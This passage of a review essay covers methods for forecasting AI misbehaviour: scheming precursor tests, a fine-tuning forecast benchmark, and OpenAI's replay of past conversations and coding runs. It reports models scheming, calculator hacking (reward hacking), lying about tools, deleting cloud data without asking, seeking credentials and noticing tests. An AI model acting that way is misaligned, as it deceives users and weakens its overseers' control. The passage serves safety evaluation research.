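Apollo Research built the precursor tests in May 2024 to measure abilities that scheming seemed to require. Some tested whether a model could reason about itself. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter scrambled, which required noticing the filter and editing the list of blocked words. Others tested whether the model could keep track of what someone else knew. In one of these, it had to plan a party without revealing a baby's gender to the parent. In December 2024, Apollo Research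 published tests of scheming itself. Both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model received.

Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on every test and fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores. The fit was poor overall. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting scores on the easy scheming tests, but the hard precursor tests were either no help or misleading.

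A linear fit can understate how useful a precursor is. If self-reasoning is necessary for scheming but not sufficient, a capable model can score high on self-reasoning and never scheme. The line would then fit badly, but self-reasoning could still be a perfect warning sign, provided that no model schemed without first scoring high on it.

Apollo Research also tested for this by trying 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. A useful pair would support a claim such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs had few misses, but often only because hardly any model could reach the scheming threshold. Many of the more demanding pairs missed models that schemed. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions, which is stronger evidence against the precursors than the poor linear fit.

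The hard precursors caused part of the failure. They often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing that something was altering the model's own output, and even very capable models often scored zero, so these tests couldn't give an early warning. The precursors also correlated strongly with general capability (0.82), while the correlation for the scheming tests was 0.41 and not statistically significant. Apollo Research suggests that its scheming tests measure willingness as well as ability, and a test of ability alone would miss willingness.

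Apollo Research calls the work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. The comparison was also made in hindsight, with no models held out. Apollo Research points out that an evaluator in 2024 could not have known which later tests the precursors would predict best, so a real forecast would have done worse. It recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

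### Forecasting from the training data

Some predictions have to be made before there is a model to test. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can make a model misbehave in ways that have little to do with the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about predicting this misbehaviour. Each question names one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy, and the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on that dataset will make the failure more common.

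Chen and colleagues settled the forecasting questions by fine-tuning the models and then testing each one on 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode. They asked each question 20 times, and exactly one option per question was misaligned. The answer to a forecasting question is yes if the model picks the misaligned option significantly more often than it did before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would typically cause.

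The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets, with both the models and the datasets held out from the forecaster's training. It has 426 questions, 95 of which have the answer yes. This is close to the situation before a release, except that all 16 failure modes also appear in the training data.

Their own forecaster combines four signals in a logistic regression:

- how often the failure mode emerged in the training runs
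- a language model's rating of how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure
- the highest such rating for any failure mode, as a measure of how broadly harmful the dataset is
- how often the target model picked misaligned answers before fine-tuning

The table gives each forecaster's AUROC for telling "yes" cases from "no" cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
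|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting itself | 0.45 |
| Frontier models with a simple prompt | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| The failure mode's past frequency alone | 0.71 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' results on the same dataset | 0.72–0.76 |
| The four signals combined | 0.80 |

The combined forecaster also had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It scored 0.134, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Only 22% of the cases were yes, so always answering 22% is a harder baseline to beat. That would score 0.173, and the forecaster's error is about a quarter lower.

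The forecaster's success comes partly from reading the dataset, without which its AUROC falls to 0.74. Three of its four signals are identical for every target model, so it captures what models have in common but misses much of how they differ, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Chen and colleagues attributed 8% of the variation in training outcomes to failure modes, 33% to datasets and 19% to models. The remaining 40% came from particular pairings of model and dataset and from noise in the labels.

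The published standard error of about 0.03 understates the uncertainty. All 426 questions come from 27 fine-tuned models, but Chen and colleagues calculated the error by resampling the questions as if they were independent. When they redrew the split at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

The outcomes are also multiple-choice answers rather than actions, and Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters. They used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of training conversations, and fine-tuned models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose least with this filter for all four models, with one tie. They also audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another in long conversations. Misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped. They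 conclude that the filter's benefit in open-ended conversation is unclear.

### Answers about a scenario and actions in it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this gap is fundamental. They criticise any test that gives a model a short description of a situation, asks what it would do or what would be right, and treats the answer as evidence of how safe the model is in general. They say such a test assumes that the answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. They concentrate on scaffolds and describe four differences between answering and acting.

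- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few lines. An agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages, most of which are irrelevant.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire normally ends after one answer. An agent sees the results of what it does and adapts over many steps.
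- **Internal processing.** A scaffold adds memory, planning and prompts that direct the model's reasoning.

Some of their evidence is only loosely related to safety. For example, they mention a scaffold that raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, which shows that scaffolds change what a model can do but not what it is inclined to do. They also point out that small changes in wording can change a model's answers. But averaging over many wordings would remove some of that noise, and Contreras's questionnaire failed even though its averages were very reliable.

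Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most relevant evidence compares the same model in chat and as an agent. In work they cite, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even though no one had made a special attempt to bypass their safety training. In another experiment, researchers applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their reasoning and evidence are preliminary, and that whether a model's answers predict how it acts as an agent is an open empirical question.

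The held-out results support their conclusion but only part of their explanation. For agentic misalignment, Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the full text of each scenario, including every email. The models still predicted their own behaviour poorly, putting their misalignment rates close to zero, on average 33 percentage points too low. Missing context can't explain that error, because the models had the same information when predicting as when acting.

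Scaffolds can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed to describe their behaviour in ordinary chat. Their estimates based on a description had a simple average correlation of 0.02 across the five evaluations in the table without agents and 0.07 across the four with them. For estimates based on the exact items, the average fell from 0.31 without agents to 0.14 with them. But the models saw only the start of each agent task, and the average correlation for predictions from other models' measured behaviour also fell, from 0.69 to 0.26. Agents' behaviour was harder to predict by either method, so the questionnaire format probably explains only part of the drop.

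Testing agents does not solve the problem by itself either. Apollo Research gave its models tools and a simple scaffold in both the precursor and the scheming tests, and the precursor tests still predicted the scheming results poorly. The second assumption, that behaviour carries over between situations, failed here, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat it only briefly. However, the short scripts with a correlation of 0.56 on agentic misalignment show that a simplified scenario can be informative if the model has to act in it instead of describing what it would do.

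Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks confined to chat. For anything broader, they want evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure, and they suggest testing it on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. A test that catches such models in many scaffolds and situations can at least detect the behaviour. But passing this check would not show that the test can predict how often a deployed model will misbehave, because a model that misbehaves consistently is much easier to catch than one that does so in 10 of every 100,000 replies.

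## Forecasting deployed behaviour by replaying real conversations

Finding out whether a test can predict how often a deployed model will misbehave requires writing down a forecast and later comparing it with production traffic. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes scoring developers on how well they predict their own models' behaviour.

### Scoring developers on their predictions

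Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, calls the exercise a prediction evaluation. A developer sees the results of some tests on a model and predicts the results of further tests without running them. A judge then scores the predictions.

In Chan's main example, a regulator must approve high-risk models before release. The regulator builds new tests that cover the same tasks as the developer's own but with a wider range of inputs, then describes them to the developer, who predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its test results generalise. The regulator could then demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

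Chan sets the chance baseline at about 50%, which is too low if most of the answers are the same. If a model succeeds on 90% of the tests, a developer can score 90% by always predicting success. Chan also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

Overestimating a model's safety may do more harm than underestimating it, so a regulator might want to penalise overestimates more heavily. Chan warns that this would give developers a reason to exaggerate every danger, and suggests judging developers' reasoning as well as their answers. Chan is also unsure that the exercise is worth the trouble, because a developer with doubts could run more tests instead.

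Even a developer with a perfect record under this scheme would have predicted only more test results. OpenAI instead used production traffic as the outcome to predict. Three of its researchers published a post on "production evaluations" in December 2025. Williams and colleagues used slightly refined versions of the post's misalignment categories in their deployment simulation paper, which appeared in June 2026 and was revised in July.

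### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation means replaying prefixes from earlier real use with a new model to forecast its behaviour after release. It has five steps.

1. **Sample prefixes.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps the prefix that ends with each message.
2. **Generate replies.** The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
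3. **Look for new behaviours.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. **Count.** The developer adds any new behaviour to its list and freezes a grading prompt for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders label the new model's production traffic. The developer checks whether it missed any important behaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction it expected, and how close the forecast rates were.

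Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from its replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, and write these replies as $5.4 \to 5.2$. Because the prefixes are a random sample of real use, the flagged share of replies is a direct estimate of the deployed rate.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. The simulation therefore can't show how users would adapt to the new model over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more exchanges did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

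### The conversations

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their Thinking versions. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader.

The analysis of GPT-5.4 covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools or claiming to be working in the background.

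The study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The forecasts and outcomes therefore describe ordinary chat, and the rates could be quite different for businesses or coding agents.

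The number of replies used to calculate each rate is less clear. The published extremism rate for GPT-5 is 0.1 per 100,000, but one case in 200,000 replies would give a rate of 0.5. The rate must come from more replies than the stated number of conversations, perhaps because the team graded several replies from some conversations. If so, this clustering of replies would make the published error bars too narrow.

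### How the scoring works

Williams and colleagues describe most of their results with the multiplicative error, which becomes infinite if either the forecast or the outcome is zero. To avoid this, they use *Jeffreys smoothing*, which adds half a case to the count. With $K$ cases in $N$ replies, the smoothed rate is

$$\frac{K+\frac{1}{2}}{N+1}$$

Zero cases in 100,000 replies then count as 0.5, and 25 cases as 25.5, so smoothing matters only when cases are very rare.

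For their formal tests, they used the *binomial negative log-likelihood* (NLL). For a forecast rate $p$, the NLL per reply is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

This score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were the true rate. Lower is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest expected score.

The category "hate" shows how it works. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 per 100,000, and the production rate was 39.0. GPT-5.2's rate had been 17.9, so someone who assumed that nothing would change would have forecast 17.9. When a behaviour is rare, the gap between a forecast's NLL and that of a perfect forecast is very nearly

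$$p - q + q\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

where $q$ is the observed rate. With rates in cases per 100,000, the two penalties are

- simulation: 25.1 − 39.0 + 39.0 × ln(39.0 ÷ 25.1) = 3.3
- no change: 17.9 − 39.0 + 39.0 × ln(39.0 ÷ 17.9) = 9.3

The simulation's penalty is lower by 6.0 per 100,000 replies, which matches the published difference of 5.99. The multiplicative errors agree, at 1.6× for the simulation and 2.2× for predicting no change.

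The two measures can rank forecast errors differently. For a given multiplicative error, the NLL penalty grows in proportion to the rate. The extremism forecast was off by 3.5× (1.3 against 4.6) and has a penalty of 2.5, while the forecast for fabricated facts was off by only 2.5× (127.2 against 322.3) but has a penalty of 105. The most common behaviours therefore largely determine the results of the formal tests. This is reasonable if every case does equal harm, but a developer may well care more about one reply that assists extremists than about one invented fact.

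### Against Challenging Prompts

The team compared its forecasts with two baselines. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories and so gives 27 comparisons across the three launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

In 13 of these comparisons, the production rate changed by at least 1.5×. Williams and colleagues report that the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, both methods were close to chance, with the simulation right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9.

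Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. None of the models failed any extremism prompt, so the scores were tied at every launch, and the team counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Counting the ties as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change, but much of the simulation's lead comes from the extremism test.

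The simulation forecast rates with a lower NLL than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine GPT-5.4 categories. Challenging Prompts did better on harassment, self-harm and violence. Almost all of the simulation's overall advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the team's fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the production rate was 11.4.

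Challenging Prompts is a weak alternative for forecasting deployed behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average production traffic.

### Against the assumption that nothing changes

The other baseline was the previous model's production rate. The simulation had a lower (better) NLL than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average NLL was slightly higher.

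The team tested the difference with a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The team therefore flipped the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. In 66% of them, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as it did in the real data, so $p$ = 0.66. (The test treats the categories as independent, although one flaw in the replay set-up could push several forecasts the same way.)

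Three common or badly forecast behaviours account for most of this result. The simulation did much worse than the baseline on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It did better than the baseline on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise, but this gain offset only about 60% of the loss on the other two.

Multiplicative errors calculated from the published rates slightly favour the simulation. The median error is about 1.5× for both methods, but five of the simulation's 20 forecasts were off by more than 2×, compared with seven for the baseline. All five of the simulation's were too low, which Chan considers worse than forecasts that are too high.

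Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the baseline hard to beat, and the replay set-up has a fixed bias that matters most when the true rate barely changes. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the other nine.

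OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), compares the simulation with both baselines only in the categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, on the grounds that these matter most, and omits the overall result. This selection favours the simulation, because the baseline that assumes no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in every one of those categories. A developer cannot know before a release which categories these will be, so the comparison is no evidence that simulation is the better single method for all 20. Simulation can still warn of a large change, which a forecast that repeats the previous rate never can.

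### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. This misuse of the browser is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in a way its trainers didn't intend. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and according to OpenAI, its rate in that model was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if they had run it then. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it rests on one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the audit.

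GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking had been 11.0 per 100,000. The forecast of 1.7 for GPT-5.4 implied that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of that, but it tripled.

The team attributes most of this miss to differences between the replay set-up and the live product. The behaviour depends on a browser tool, which is hard to replay faithfully. But lying about tools also depends on tools, and that forecast was accurate, so a developer couldn't have told from the kind of behaviour alone which forecast to trust. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

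### What the team registered, and when

To avoid fitting the method to the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses on a public archive, together with their forecasts and statistical tests:

- **H1:** the simulation beats the assumption that nothing changes.
- **H2:** the simulation beats Challenging Prompts.
- **H3:** no new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

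They registered the original forecasts on 6 March 2026 and describe this as before the launch. (They planned to start measuring seven days after launch, and their sample starts on 12 March, which would put the launch on 5 March. A difference in time zones may explain the conflict.)

The new forecasts of 20 April used a more realistic replay set-up but the same hypotheses, categories, measurement period and tests. By then GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than six weeks, so even without looking at the outcomes, team members could have formed an impression of its behaviour that they could not have had before launch.

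After they looked at the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the baselines. One was a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was the mistaken rate of 74 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. These are the $p$-values at each stage:

| Forecasts | H1: beats no change | H2: beats Challenging Prompts |
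|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

H1's failure at every stage is the clearest result. In April, the average NLL favoured the simulation, but not significantly. The difference between that average and the corrected one is due entirely to the mistaken figure of 74.

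No valid confirmatory result supports H2. The March forecasts were not significant. The April forecasts were, but against a baseline that contained an error. The corrected comparison is narrowly significant, but Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's production traffic, which is consistent with H3. This conclusion assumes the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

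The other results, including the counts of correct directions, are descriptive. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also retrospective, so the production data already existed when the team developed the method. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered but doesn't mention that the team replaced them after the launch.

Registration also doesn't provide the independent judge that Chan had in mind. OpenAI chose the categories, ran the graders and measured the outcomes itself. It published only aggregate rates, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the labels.

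### How a correlation of 0.91 can hide large errors

Over the three launches, the team had 60 pairs of forecast and production rates, one for each category at each launch. Their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, but some of the forecasts were still several times too high or too low.

A forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common and which are rare, because their rates differ so much. For GPT-5.4, production rates ran from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, an almost 150-fold range.

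Suppose three behaviours have true rates of 2, 20 and 200, and the forecasts are 4, 10 and 400. Every forecast is wrong by a factor of 2, but the correlation between the forecasts and the true rates on a logarithmic scale is 0.94. Tripling all three forecasts would leave this correlation unchanged, because it is not affected by any error that multiplies every forecast by the same amount.

We can estimate the error that a correlation of 0.91 allows. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the true log rates and $s$ for that of the forecast errors on the same scale. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, then

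$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\sigma^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.91 means $s$ is 0.46 times $\sigma$. For GPT-5.4's categories, $\sigma$ is about 1.5 in natural logarithms, so $s$ is about 0.69, or a factor of 2. If the errors were normally distributed, about one forecast in 20 would be off by a factor of nearly 4 or more. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

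Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published forecasts correlate at about 0.88 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale. The rates from the previous model, GPT-5.2, correlate at about 0.87 with the same outcomes and require no simulation. Most of the forecasts' correlation therefore reflects behaviours keeping a similar order of frequency from one model to the next.

Correlating the changes is more informative. For each behaviour, the predicted change is the logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to GPT-5.2's rate, and the actual change is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to GPT-5.2's rate. The correlation between them is about 0.4 with all 20 categories and about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Even these figures may be somewhat too high, because errors in GPT-5.2's measured rates affect both changes alike, as with the shared success rates in Duan's study. The simulation does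 seem to contain real information about what will change, but one large error can obscure much of it.

### Forecasts with later releases

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts when it releases new models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the company replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment and forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of the new model's replies would violate its harassment policy. The forecast covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in practice because of its other safeguards.

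OpenAI also called the method experimental and acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. For instance, the simulation pointed to a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, such as the grader mistaking a deleted name for an invented one.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the replay set-up had changed so much by July that comparing these GPT-5.5 forecasts with production rates would not be fair. OpenAI promises to prioritise such comparisons for future releases.

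For harassment, the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 8.6 violations per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the July set-up, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the measurement.

OpenAI found two statistically significant differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000, and disallowed replies about mental health to fall from about 30 to 20. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so up to one false positive is expected for every ten categories with no real change.

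The GPT-5.6 card also gives a median error of 1.2×, which isn't comparable with the 1.5× figure. OpenAI obtained it by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with production. This tests how faithful the replay is, but leaves out the error that arises when a new model's users ask for different things.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, once with Astra and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

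Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 70%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, mentions of being tested appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, and Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

OpenAI presents the result as a signal about internal use, because outside customers give the agent different work. A lower rate of flags on routine engineering tasks is also weak evidence about how Astra would act in unusual, higher-stakes situations. The card's sections on model safety and alignment do not report how the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol compared with its production traffic.

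## Where the forecast error comes from and how much would remain

OpenAI's replay forecasts had a median error of 1.5×, and the worst was off by 21×. Some of this error came from a replay set-up that didn't match the live product, and some came from users, who sent GPT-5.4 different messages from the ones they had sent to earlier models. Better engineering can remove the error from the set-up, but before a release a developer can do much less about the error from changes in users' messages.

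### Three comparisons

To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer, a second time, messages from its own deployment. This *same-model replay* gave them a third rate for each behaviour, alongside the forecast (measured from GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment) and the production rate. They compared the three rates in pairs.

| Rates compared | What differs between them | What the gap measures |
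|---|---|---|
| Same-model replay and production | The replay set-up and the live product | Environment error |
| Forecast and same-model replay | Conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from GPT-5.4's | Prefix error |
| Forecast and production | Both | The whole forecast error |

Write $F$ for the forecast, $S$ for the same-model replay and $P$ for production. The errors multiply:

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{P}$$

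Williams and colleagues note that the error from using old conversations and the error from the replay set-up can partly cancel. If the old conversations double the forecast and the replay set-up halves every rate, the forecast is exactly right. If each inflates it by a factor of 1.5, it is 2.25 times too high. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the replay is realistic, and fixing the replay can make some forecasts worse.

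To the team's surprise, the environment caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error among the 20 behaviours would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. If the change in conversations explains at most a factor of 2.5 of that, the environment explains a factor of at least 8.

The 2.5× figure assumes that a perfect environment would show the same gap between old and new conversations as the flawed one did. This may not hold for calculator hacking. If the replay rarely gave GPT-5.4 an opportunity to misuse the browser, it suppressed the behaviour in both, and comparing them can't show how often the missing cases would have occurred in each. There were also very few cases to compare. If the forecast rests on about 200,000 replies, one for each GPT-5.2 conversation, its rate of 1.7 per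 100,000 comes from about three cases, whereas the production rate would have given about 70.

Prefix error also covers both changes in what users want and differences in the earlier replies. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and the production sample from 12 to 26 March, which leaves at least 40 days for users' requests to change. In longer conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in the old sample and GPT-5.4 wrote them in the new one, and a model may behave differently when it continues a conversation that another model began.

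### What was wrong with the environment

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated the replayed answers with different software from the pipeline that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that the replay also left out some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Omitting them would make forecasts too high, so it can't explain the worst errors, which were all underestimates.

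Harassment shows how much the forecast can depend on the set-up. The card's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 99.9534% compliance with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. In April, the team used a more realistic replay and forecast 36.5. The production rate was 63.4, so the error grew from 1.4× to 1.7×, even though the April forecasts were better on average.

The replay had underestimated harassment before. Williams and colleagues list simulated rates of 34.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, while the production rates were 70.4 and 56.0. If the replay distorts a behaviour by the same factor for every model, a developer can cancel the distortion by using the simulation only to predict the change:

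$$\text{corrected forecast} = \text{old model's production rate}\times\frac{\text{new model's simulated rate}}{\text{old model's simulated rate}}$$

For harassment in GPT-5.4, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6, or 54.4 per 100,000, which is off by 1.2× instead of 1.7×. Across the nine categories of disallowed content for which the paper lists all the necessary rates, the correction lowers the median error from about 1.5× to about 1.25×, but it raises the error for non-violent wrongdoing from 1.05× to 1.4×. These outcomes were already known when the correction was calculated, so it needs to be tested on a future launch.

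OpenAI uses part of this approach in the GPT-5.6 card, comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model to remove distortions that affect both. The comparison fails when the simulated environment affects the two models differently. For example, if only the new model has learned to misuse a tool, and the replay handles that tool badly, the problem won't show up in the old model's rates.

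### Simulating the tools

Coding agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. A single run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and other systems. A developer usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state. It also can't safely let an unreleased model act on the live systems, because the model could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. When the tested model issues a command, this *tool simulator* returns what the real tool would plausibly have returned. The team gave the simulator four aids:

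- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce temporary faults such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the files in an isolated container, where it can run commands that don't need a network.
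- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, sampled uniformly from the runs for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original runs. GPT-5.5 repeated the final turn of each, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. Another instance of GPT-5.4, acting as judge, was given the shared beginning and the two endings in random order, and had to pick the real ending.

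Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up. Agents revised the prompts for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately making the simulation more convincing and the judge more discerning.

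### What passing the test leaves unproved

A simulator can pass this test and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, because nearly all runs contain no serious misbehaviour. In April 2026, OpenAI put the rate of severity 3 behaviour, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, at 0.01% of runs for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a simulator prevented all such behaviour, and the judge spotted the simulation in each of those runs but guessed on the rest. The judge would then mistake 49.995% of simulated endings for real ones, instead of 50%.

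The simulated endings also came from GPT-5.5, while the real ones came from GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories during pre-deployment testing. The judge could still hardly tell the two kinds of ending apart, so the test is not very sensitive to differences in misbehaviour.

The simulation is likely to be least accurate when the new model takes steps that the old model never took. The original run then gives the simulator little guidance, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, so the simulator has to work out or invent more of the responses. A new kind of misbehaviour may well begin with such steps.

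The result may also depend on the judge. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol judge simulations of its own runs, and the simulated version won only 42% of the time. The simulator had the same four kinds of aid. GPT-5.6 Sol may be a better judge than GPT-5.4, or its runs may be harder to simulate, and the published result doesn't show which.

Comparing rates is a more direct check. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 repeat its own coding runs with simulated tools, the misalignment rates were, in the company's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is encouraging, but for rare behaviours the error bars can be wide enough to hide a large difference.

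The best evidence so far comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, it took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. The card doesn't give the monitored rates. Some of the replayed runs also came from a near-final version of Sol itself, and a developer wouldn't have such runs before any use of the new model.

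### Changes from week to week

Even a perfect replay would not remove the error caused by changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues compared the weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to see how quickly they changed. They dropped weeks with less than half the usual amount of data, and left out GPT-5.4 because its sample covered too little of its deployment.

The median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. For a typical behaviour, the choice of weeks affected the measured rate more than the change of model did. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger than the variation within one, so the largest changes came with new models.

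Some of the weekly variation came from users, and some came from OpenAI updating the system prompt and making other adjustments during the deployments. A forecaster inside the company might know about such changes in advance and could then predict some of the variation they cause.

Chance also makes the weekly rates vary. The 200,000 GPT-5 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 15,000 a week. With one graded reply per conversation, a behaviour with a rate of 20 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, but could easily appear once or six times even if neither the users nor the model changed. The weekly rates may be based on more replies than this, but Williams and colleagues do not mention correcting for chance when they summarise the variation.

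Taking the result at face value, the paper suggests that forecasts should use the most recent conversations available. The GPT-5.4 forecast used a longer window because a longer window covers a wider range of requests and is less affected by the season. More recent conversations would probably reduce the prefix error, so some of the 2.5× error is also avoidable.

### Four candidate floors

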